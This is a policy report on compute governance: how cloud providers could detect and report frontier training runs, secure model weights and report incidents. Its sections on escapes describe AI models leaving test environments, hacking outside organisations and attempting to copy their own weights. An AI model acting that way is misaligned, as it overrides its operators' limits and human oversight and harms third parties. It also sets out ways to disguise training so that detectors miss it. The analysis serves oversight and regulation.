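A provider's most reliable evidence is its billing records, which show which chips a customer rents, how many and for how long. The customer can hardly falsify these records, because the provider controls the machines. To keep its clusters running properly, the provider also measures their power use and the traffic between servers, and some providers record how busy each chip and its memory are. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often use such measurements to improve their services. A customer can distort the measurements by changing its software, but this usually slows its work.

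Cloud companies normally read a customer's code, training data or settings only for maintenance or when the law compels them. They therefore can't tell, for example, whether a model has passed a safety test. A colocation operator sees even less, mainly how much power its tenant uses.

Some chips could let a customer prove one fact while keeping everything else secret. Nvidia's H100, for example, has a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that the cloud company can't look into. A developer might use it to show that it ran a certain safety test or left certain data out of training. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated this use in commercial conditions.

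### How long 10²⁶ operations take

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has used from billing records alone, a method Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Training might use 40% of that speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so each chip would complete 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A customer with 100,000 chips would need 29 days.

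The same calculation can be done from a site's power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) gives the rated power of an eight-chip H100 server as 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A site with a critical IT load of 10 megawatts could therefore run about 7,700 chips and would need just over a year to complete 10²⁶ operations. The rating is conservative, since one test measured a peak of 8.4 kilowatts per server. At that level, the site could run about 9,500 chips and finish in ten months.

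Newer chips shorten these times. The table compares the H100 with a chip that performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and accounts for 1.8 kilowatts, roughly the figures for Nvidia's B200.

| | Older chip | Newer chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours for 10²⁶ operations | 69 million | 31 million |
| Time on 100,000 chips | 29 days | 13 days |
| Chips on a 10-megawatt site | 7,700 | 5,600 |
| Time on a 10-megawatt site | 376 days | 231 days |
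| Power needed to finish in 90 days | 42 MW | 26 MW |

The newer chips do about 60% more computing per megawatt than the older ones. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's speed and would cut the 26 megawatts in the last row to about 13. A threshold in megawatts therefore corresponds to more computing as chips improve, and lawmakers would have to keep lowering it if they wanted it to represent a fixed amount.

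For runs of 10²⁶ operations this does not matter much yet. A site that could finish one in 90 days would exceed the 10-megawatt thresholds in Singapore's foundational licence and in the British bill's rules for own-use data centres. But a run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 4.2 megawatts of the older chips or 2.6 of the newer ones. A 2.6-megawatt site would be too small for either of Singapore's licences, and the British bill would cover it only if it served other organisations.

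### Telling training from other work

Compute accounting shows how large a training run could have been, but the customer might instead have run a hundred small experiments or served a chatbot. To distinguish between these uses, the provider has to look at how the chips behave.

During training, all the chips work on a batch of data, exchange their results, adjust the model's weights and start again, about once a second. Power use rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate. Inference has no such rhythm because users' requests arrive at random. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as keeping thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months. The servers' power use also peaks at the same time. According to research that Vercellino and colleagues review, this leaves an operator with only about 3% spare power capacity, compared with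 about 21% for inference.

Early evidence that software could recognise these patterns came from supercomputers. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy after being trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs. Heim and colleagues doubt this result would carry over to commercial clouds, where hardware and software vary more. They also think even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

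More recent results are better. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of chip. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, without access to anyone's code or data. But the largest machines had eight chips, so the experiments don't show how well the method works on a cluster of 50,000 chips.

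If a cloud company applied a test with that error rate to 10,000 customers who were not training anything, it would wrongly flag about 306 of them. If it first used billing records to narrow the test to, say, 30 customers with more than 10,000 chips each, it would expect about one false alarm. It could also watch those customers for weeks, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's figures are for 30-second recordings.

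### Customers who hide their training

A customer who wants to avoid scrutiny can try to make training look like something else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to catch them. They slowed the chips down, mixed training with inference and imitated cryptocurrency mining. The classifier's average accuracy on disguises it had not seen before was 92.2%.

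Training was hardest to detect when the evader could study the classifier. One trick was to place four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second recordings, so that it filled less than half of either. Another was to run a copy of the classifier and pause the training whenever the copy began to flag it. Such methods escaped detection up to 94% of the time at first. After being retrained on similar tricks, the classifier detected between 43% and 87% of new ones.

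Training is difficult to disguise because it uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. After each forward pass, the chips must work backwards through the model to adjust its weights, and this backward pass takes twice as much computing as the forward one. An evader can draw this energy more slowly, but then the run takes longer.

A cloud company can trust its chips' readings if its customer cannot alter them, but a government that suspects the company cannot trust them, because the company controls the hardware and can send false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The methods they tried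 for disguising the workload slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Metering the power supply to a whole building would be more practical than putting probes on every chip, which would be expensive and intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for such a meter. It tracks the rhythm of training as it drifts, using a technique from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs over a full day.

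That disguise also made the model learn less efficiently. In small experiments, the developer needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so hiding it this way might cost an extra $129 million to $371 million.

These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings, so the detector is untested in a real data centre. Other workloads with a similar pattern of power use would also trigger it. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, but the regulators in Singapore and Britain would learn only how much power a site can supply.

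A customer can also hide a run by splitting it between providers. If it rents 100,000 of the older chips for two weeks from each of three companies in turn, it can complete more than 10²⁶ operations, but no company sees more than half that number. Heim and colleagues therefore want companies to record how fast a customer is computing as well as the total number of operations. Each company would then know that the customer was on course to reach 10²⁶ within a month.

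### What providers would do with the information

The four roles that Heim and colleagues propose would require very different things of a cloud company. One role, securing AI systems, mostly extends what large companies already do, such as guarding buildings and keeping customers' data separate. Heim and colleagues think these precautions protect well against opportunistic thieves but not against state-backed hackers.

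Keeping records is also easy, since companies already collect most of the information. The government might receive only anonymous totals, which could show, for example, how computing was spread across the economy. After an accident, investigators could look up who had trained the model that caused it.

Verification requires the provider to check what its customers tell it. Before providing a large cluster, it would confirm the customer's identity and ask what the cluster was for. If the customer said inference but the chips' activity looked like training, the provider would ask for an explanation and might report the case. Heim and colleagues suggest random checks for less risky customers and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

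To enforce the rules, a provider could slow a customer's work, take back some of the chips or close the account. It could also refuse to start a run above a compute threshold until the customer showed that it had notified the government. It could not yet block one dangerous model and let the customer's other work continue, because it can't see which model is running.

Cloud providers may not be impartial, because some have close financial ties to the developers they would check, such as Amazon's with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for compute providers, like those for operators of other critical infrastructure. Singapore is about to issue such licences, but they do not require providers to monitor what customers compute.

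### The thresholds in Executive Order 14110

The revoked Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required owners of computing clusters to report a cluster's location and total computing power if the cluster could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and its network carried more than 100 gigabits a second.

A cluster built from the older chip in the table would need 100,000 chips and about 130 megawatts to reach 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster half that size would not have had to be reported, although it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. Heim and colleagues accepted that the cluster threshold would miss some sites capable of frontier training, but thought the government could still use it to identify the companies that mattered.

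The threshold for training runs now looks too high as well. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That total includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post on the disclosure (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The order would not have required Anthropic to report those runs. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same threshold, so its safety duties would not apply to those models either.

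The forum post calls the news very bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish wrote "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, the threshold still covers some of the most capable models but misses others that are nearly as capable.

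Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, McCandlish said, according to 凤凰网. McCandlish added that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals and that the change would therefore affect it more than most of them.

### Why the same number of operations means less each year

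A lower threshold will also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Nesov estimates that methods introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third. If that happened every year, a threshold would have to fall about tenfold every two years to keep covering the same capabilities.

The effect may be weaker for small developers. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help most in very large runs. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small company that copied the technique would gain much less from it than a leading laboratory.

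Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without a larger pretraining run. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from an article by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, on three successive versions of Claude Sonnet. The versions had nearly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. A regulator who looked only at pretraining would have had little reason to treat these models differently.

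Reinforcement learning may also be harder for a provider to recognise. The model typically makes many attempts at a problem, and software then adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Making the attempts is the same kind of work as inference, so the provider could see long stretches of inference separated by short bursts of training. This pattern resembles one of the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari tested. Their classifier learned mostly from other kinds of training, so its accuracy on undisguised reinforcement learning could be lower than 98.2%.

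Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. This computation happens after training, so it does not count towards a threshold on training operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as such methods improve.

A provider could avoid the distinction by looking at a developer's total computing use, but for the largest developers the total reveals little about any single run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). A run of 10²⁶ operations costing $139 million would be about 1.4% of that. If Anthropic had spent all the money on the older chips at $2 an hour, it would have used 10²⁶ operations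 every day or two.

The total might still be worth regulating for its own sake. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favours limits on the computing that laboratories use for research. Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling computing while labour stays the same speeds up progress by about 37%. The argument does not depend on that exact equation. Billing records could support a limit on research computing if the cloud company could separate research from inference for ordinary users.

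McCandlish thinks rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. A cloud company can't measure either, so regulators would depend on the developer for that information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company divides its computing. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. A provider's records could help the evaluators check the total, because they come from a different company than the one being examined.

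### Confidentiality

A provider's measurements can reveal trade secrets even if they include no code or data. Laboratories usually keep the size of their training runs secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures had a competitive downside. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also trains rival models. It already has the billing records, but a duty to analyse Anthropic's work closely would give it a reason to learn more. The law would at least have to stop the staff who did the analysis from sharing their findings with Google's own developers.

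More detailed measurements carry a greater risk of exposing the customer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design and weights. A probe that takes ten million readings a second could therefore be as useful to a spy as to an inspector. A building meter that takes two readings a second reveals far less but can still detect training, at least in simulations. This is a good reason to start with billing records and slow meters, and to take more detailed measurements only when those contradict what the customer has declared.

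Privacy law is a smaller obstacle because the EU's data-protection rules protect individuals, and the customers who rent enough chips for a frontier run are companies. Heim and colleagues' proposal would not apply to anyone else.

Customers abroad might object more to the US government receiving reports about them than to the provider knowing what they are doing. A French developer may accept that Amazon knows about its training run but not want US officials to know. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that American providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would agree to share some of the information with the United States.

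## Would security duties and incident reports cover the dangers of a training run?

A cloud company that never examines its customers' work may still have to report events that affect a training run. Suppose again that a developer rents 50,000 chips from a cloud company, which keeps them in a hall leased from a colocation operator. A cooling failure could halt the run. Intruders could copy the model's weights from the cloud company's storage. A model could escape its test environment and get into other organisations' systems. Or the run could finish with every machine working normally and produce a model that can help terrorists make biological weapons.

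### Who would have to report

The table applies to compute providers large enough for each regime to cover them. The providers' duties in the American, Singaporean and British rows have not yet taken effect. "Victim" means the organisation whose systems the escaped model enters.

| Regime | Recipient and deadline | Outage halts the run | Weights stolen from the cloud company | Model under test reaches outside systems | Dangerous capability, systems normal |
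|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 | National response team or authority; 24 hours, then 72 hours | Cloud company or colocation operator, above set limits | Cloud company | Victim, if covered | Nobody |
| US: CIRCIA | CISA; 72 hours | Either company, if a cyber incident was the cause | Cloud company, and probably the developer | Victim, if covered | Nobody |
| South Korea: Network Act | Science ministry or KISA; 24 hours for intrusions | Colocation operator, or a tenant that controls its own hall, after a long outage | Cloud company | Victim, if it is a service provider | Nobody |
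| Singapore: both acts | IMDA; deadline undecided | Licensed company, above limits still to be set | Cloud company | Victim, if it owns a critical system (to the cybersecurity commissioner) | Nobody |
| UK: pending bill | Regulator and National Cyber Security Centre; 24 hours, then 72 hours | Either company, if the effect was or could have been significant | Cloud company | Victim, if covered | Nobody |
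| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Australian Signals Directorate; 12 or 72 hours | Operator, for a cyber incident at a critical asset | Operator, if the data centre is a critical asset | Victim, if it runs a critical asset | Nobody |

Whether the outage must be reported in the EU depends on what counts as "the service". If cooling fails for 40 minutes only in the developer's hall, the cloud company can argue that its service as a whole kept running. With only one customer affected, it would then probably not have to report until its losses passed €500,000, which would take about five hours. The colocation operator would find this harder to argue, because it must report limited availability after an hour, however few users are affected. In the United States and Australia, where the duties concern cyber incidents, a simple cooling failure would probably not be reportable.

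These laws deal with outages better than with the other three events, but outages are the least dangerous of the four. Developers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the latest one. In its incident report, the provider would describe the failed equipment and the repair, and would have no reason to mention the model.

A theft of model weights is harder to notice, because the originals stay in place and nothing stops working. An intruder who breaks into the cloud company's storage causes an incident at the cloud company. But if the intruder logs in with a researcher's stolen password, the service is being used as designed, and the cloud company could treat the theft as the customer's problem. The developer may fall outside NIS2, so in the EU nobody might have to report the theft. Under the American proposal, a large developer would probably have to report it however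 the thief got in.

Even a prompt report might not show how serious the theft was. The European tests for severity are based on users, hours and euros, so the theft of a frontier model would count as a data breach affecting one customer. The cloud company must assess the severity within 72 hours, but it may not know what the stolen files contained.

### A model that leaves its test environment

Such escapes have already happened. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed cases from the summer of 2026 in which their models left test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. If so, the companies missed most of them, and a duty to report would not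 have helped with escapes that nobody noticed.

If an AI model escaped and broke into other organizations' systems, the duty to report it under infrastructure law would fall mainly on the victims. A power company would have to report the break-in, but the owner of a small website usually wouldn't. Victims may never learn that the intruder was an AI model, so if one model broke into five companies, the authorities might receive five reports of apparently unrelated attacks.

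CISA wants better data so that it can connect such reports. According to Mascellino, it announced a new form on 9 November 2026, on which victims report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A victim could record the model's methods under those headings, but CISA would still not know that a developer's test had gone wrong.

The cloud company has something to report only if the model breaches the company's own systems. If the model leaves through an internet connection that the developer left open, the cloud service has worked as intended. If it breaks out of its virtual machine and reads other customers' files, the company has suffered an intrusion, but European rules may not require a report. Under those rules, a data breach that affects only a few users is reportable if the company suspects a malicious act, and there may be no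 malicious person behind a model that exceeds its instructions. In practice the company would probably report anyway, because in the first hours it could not tell this intrusion from any other.

The developer knows the most about what happened. It usually has no duty under these regimes, because the damage was to somebody else's systems.

### A run that goes as planned

A training run that produces a dangerous model on machines that are working normally is not an incident under any of the six regimes, because nothing goes wrong with a service, a system or its data. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above its compute threshold to report on how they manage risks, but that duty is separate from incident reporting.

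A developer might voluntarily tell a government about the danger. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records a pledge by Anthropic to inform the US government if one of its models needs stronger protection than ASL-2, the second level on the company's safety scale. The pledge depends on Anthropic's own assessment of the model, and no regulator can enforce it.

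### Why weights need more than ordinary security

An operator can repair most of the failures that infrastructure regulators worry about by restoring service and compensating its customers, and the harm then stops growing. But once someone has copied a model, nobody can take the copy back.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explains why model weights attract thieves. The developer has already paid for the data, research and computing, including a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing to run it. In 2024, the computing cost less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief can also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

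Another difference is how quickly a model can be stolen. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, but copying 2 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes only about 27 minutes, so an early warning sent within 24 hours could arrive long after the thief had finished. Prompt reporting can help the authorities warn other developers and look for the culprit, but protecting the model depends on the precautions the provider took beforehand.

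### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. They then defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system can probably resist:

- SL1: amateurs and untargeted mass attacks
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target
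- SL3: major criminal groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 of them a year
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers

A developer that uses a modern cloud provider already meets much of SL1. For SL2 it must keep weights on servers and off personal devices, encrypt them whenever they move, and let outsiders review its security. Insiders remain one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 therefore limits access to a few people, who work through software that makes copying difficult, and puts the weights behind two independent layers of security. Staff also search the premises for unauthorised devices, because a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

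SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. If the hardware allowed only one megabyte a second, copying the 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days instead of 27 minutes, and the attackers would need to stay hidden throughout.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the top level's requirements. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it. The requirements are designed to resist an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The developer would train models on a network with no connection to the outside world, and keep the weights in even more restricted "enclaves" inside it. Each enclave would have to be in a single building. Any large transfer between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model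 across several sites.

Several companies would have to do this work. The building must meet American standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, so the colocation operator is involved from the start of construction. Chip makers would have to build in protections that take years to develop. Everyone with access to the most sensitive areas would need thorough vetting, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

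Some measures that keep a service running can make model weights easier to steal. South Korea, for example, requires large data-centre operators to duplicate their servers and storage. RAND recommends that developers keep weights in a small number of closely monitored places, because attackers could steal them from a less secure copy. A developer can meet both aims by keeping a few well-protected backups, but a regulator that rewards redundancy in general could encourage extra copies that make theft easier.

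### The level that developers reach today

Outsiders cannot say with confidence which security level the leading companies have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that companies do not publish this information and that some weights are still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become less common. A company that allowed this would fall short of SL2, however well it guarded its data centres. This is one person's account, and practices may differ a great deal between companies.

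There is better evidence that SL5 is still out of reach. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants developers to be able to achieve it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They point to gaps in current chips. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, the barrier that keeps the host computer out of the chip's memory depends on a separate processor. Makers of commercial chips also generally don't claim that their chips are protected against physical attack. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (August 2025), Nevo, who had led the RAND study, proposed a national programme to close such gaps in hardware, software, staffing and buildings.

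The escapes of summer 2026 are another bad sign, because a model on an SL5 network would have had no outside connection to use. But a company may guard its stored weights more carefully than its test environments, so the escapes do not show how easily someone could steal a model.

### What "appropriate and proportionate" would require

The measures NIS2 lists, such as risk analysis, encryption, multi-factor authentication and supplier checks, overlap mostly with RAND's SL2. The European Commission's advice to vet staff and watch for unusual outbound traffic is closer to SL3. The directive does not specifically call for isolated storage or a hardware limit on outgoing data.

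A regulator could argue that proportionality already requires stronger security where an incident would do more harm to society, and the theft of a model that helps with biological weapons could be catastrophic. But the provider must judge the risk, and no infrastructure regime requires it to find out what its customers are training. A cloud company that believes it is storing ordinary business files will protect them accordingly. Even a company that knows it is storing a dangerous model can point out that the law also lets it consider cost, and SL5 would be extremely expensive.

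RAND concludes that the requirements and resources of critical infrastructure sectors do not reliably produce security against foreign states. It cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that found several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US infrastructure. The assessment predates many newer rules, including national laws based on NIS2, but those rules don't set a standard designed to defeat a state's best hackers either.

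Regulators could solve part of this problem with a code of practice that makes SL3 the minimum for any site that stores frontier weights and sets a date for reaching SL4. Such a code, or the AI security standards that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants, would need a rule on who tells the provider that it is holding frontier weights. The developer is the obvious candidate.

Data-centre security also can't protect everything a rival would want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques and know-how that make models better. These are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone such as a former employee can give away an important one in a short conversation without causing any incident at the cloud company.

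### The American guidance of October 2026

The US government responded to the summer's escapes with voluntary guidance for AI developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The federal government now prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "AI".

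*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) groups the practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The general aim is for a company to limit what an agent can reach, notice when the agent does something unexpected, and be able to stop it quickly. The company should then keep the evidence and strengthen the containment before resuming the test. The reporting stage covers reports to affected organisations, the government and the public.

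The agencies also want companies to work with independent auditors and to involve senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. Johnson cites testimony that shows why outside checks are needed. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

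The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. Infrastructure law has no such definition. If a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies count the action as instructed, so the event is mainly an ordinary cyberattack. They also define a near miss, in which a control incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but did not happen.

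The agencies explain that a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments or contacts outsiders without permission may cause a control incident without harming any computer.

On 12 November Australia published similar but narrower guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, for organisations that test models' hacking abilities. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards and recommends practising emergency shutdowns. In the United States, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces plans to update the general federal guidelines on incident response. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and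 users. Compute providers are not on that list, although a cloud company might have to help shut down an agent or preserve evidence.

### What a regulator would have to add

A regulator that wants to learn of escapes would need to define incidents by their source as well as their target. It could adapt the American definition and require a report whenever an AI system takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. The developer would have to make this report, because the cloud company often can't tell what its customer instructed the model to do. The cloud company could also be required to report when it discovers that a customer's software is attacking others.

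The word "significant" is hard to apply. An agent that opens a file outside its assigned folder has overstepped its limits, but this might happen many times a day at a large developer. NIST, NSA and CISA have left a common way of scoring severity for future work. Until one exists, a regulator could start with clear events, such as any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems or any attempt by a model to copy its own weights. It would probably want reports of near misses too, since they reveal weak controls before anyone is harmed.

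An infrastructure regulator could defend this addition fairly easily, because an escaped model can threaten the services the regulator protects. The legal route would vary by jurisdiction. The European Commission can revise its tests for a significant incident, but it can't use them to extend NIS2 to developers the directive doesn't already cover. The British government's new clause on AI might create a suitable duty, since ministers have said they are considering the reporting of near misses.

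A dangerous capability involves no system failure, so the regulator needs a different reporting trigger to learn of one. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to present a "national security case", a set of claims about why a frontier system is safe enough, before deploying it. Anything that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate, and require developers to improve their security.

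Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, and a later test shows that it can. Under the proposal, the developer would have to report the result the next day, even if every server was working. The proposal starts too late to cover a training run, though, because a model may be finished months before anyone deploys it. A regulator would have to ask for the safety claims before the run begins.

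It would also have to require tests, because a developer that must report bad results but need not look for them has a reason to test less. The regulator could require the developer to check for particular dangers at fixed points during the run, for instance each time the number of training operations doubles after passing a certain threshold.

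## How much frontier training would fall outside these regimes?

Duties on compute providers affect a training run only if it takes place at a site the law covers, and most frontier training probably doesn't. Epoch AI estimates that 28 of the more than 50 large AI data centres it lists had at least the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of June 2026, enough for 10²⁶ training operations in about a month. Twenty-six of the 28 were in the United States, where membership of a critical infrastructure sector brings no general security duties. One was in China, one was in Malaysia, and none was in the European Union, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom or Australia.

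The list covered about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, and because Epoch AI concentrated on the United States, it may have missed a large site elsewhere. The estimates rely heavily on satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.5. But it would take many such errors to change the overall result.

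### Where the leading developers have their computers

The table shows some of the largest sites. Most of the power figures come from Epoch AI's dataset, and the planned figure for Hyperion comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Developer | Site | Critical IT load | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Rented from Oracle |
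| OpenAI | Fairwater, Atlanta | 636 MW | Rented from Microsoft, which also uses the site |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Rented from Amazon |
| Anthropic | Kentucky | 401 MW, due in 2027 and 2028 | 20-year lease from TeraWulf |
| Google | Around Columbus, Ohio | About 500 MW for AI | Own |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | Own |
| Meta | Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW, due in 2028 | Own |
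| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | Own, partly rented out |
| Alibaba | Zhangbei, China | Computing power of about 130,000 H100s | Own |

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports the Kentucky lease, and Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* cites the Columbus figure, which is a SemiAnalysis estimate. The numbers are approximate. Epoch AI's November ranking, for example, lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, not 1,246.

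The five largest American sites have a combined capacity of about 4.4 gigawatts, more than all the data centres in the United Kingdom and Singapore together, which have about 3.6 gigawatts.

Alibaba is the only Chinese developer that Epoch AI's list links to a specific site. Much less is known about where the other Chinese developers train, but none of the six jurisdictions' infrastructure laws would apply to a cluster in China.

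A developer with enough computers at a site to train a frontier model may not be training one there. SpaceX has been unusually clear about this, stating in its prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 in May 2026. Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus 2 and the older Colossus 1, but its co-founder Tom Brown, in a remark reported by Techopedia, was talking about running finished models on Colossus, not training new ones.

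Anthropic uses most of its computing for research. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

### What own-use exclusions leave out

Every site in the table is far above the size thresholds in the British and Singaporean rules. Coverage under this kind of regime depends on whom the sites serve. Singapore's foundational licence excludes sites that companies run for their own use, and NIS2 probably does too, but the British bill would cover them. Australia's act would normally not cover even rented sites.

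If the United States adopted a law with an own-use exclusion like Singapore's, the exclusion would hardly affect OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent almost all their computing. By Epoch AI's median estimates, these two companies accounted for 48% of the computing used by the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, including the running of finished models. Google DeepMind and SpaceX together accounted for 36%, and Meta for 16%. Meta is the clearest case of own use, since Epoch AI lists no outside users at its sites.

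Google and SpaceX both rent out computers and train their own models, so the exclusion would leave out between 16% and 52% of the five developers' computing, depending on how the law treated these two. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI laboratory and other work.

### Companies that are both provider and developer

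If Colossus 2 were in Singapore, SpaceX would not need a foundational licence while it used the site only for itself, but it probably would once it rented part of the site to Anthropic. The resulting security measures would also help protect Grok 5 if it were training in the same building with the same power and cooling.

Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX then had no other outside customers at the site, it would be using the compute only for itself and would again need no licence. But Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, so SpaceX is very unlikely to give up the contract just to avoid a licence.

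Whether Google's frontier training was covered would depend on whether the law applied to sites or companies. Google's campuses around Columbus and Omaha contain both AI and ordinary cloud computing, but it could reserve one campus for its own AI laboratory. Singapore's test applies to each data centre, so it would exclude that campus. NIS2 would still cover it if it belonged to the same legal entity as the cloud business.

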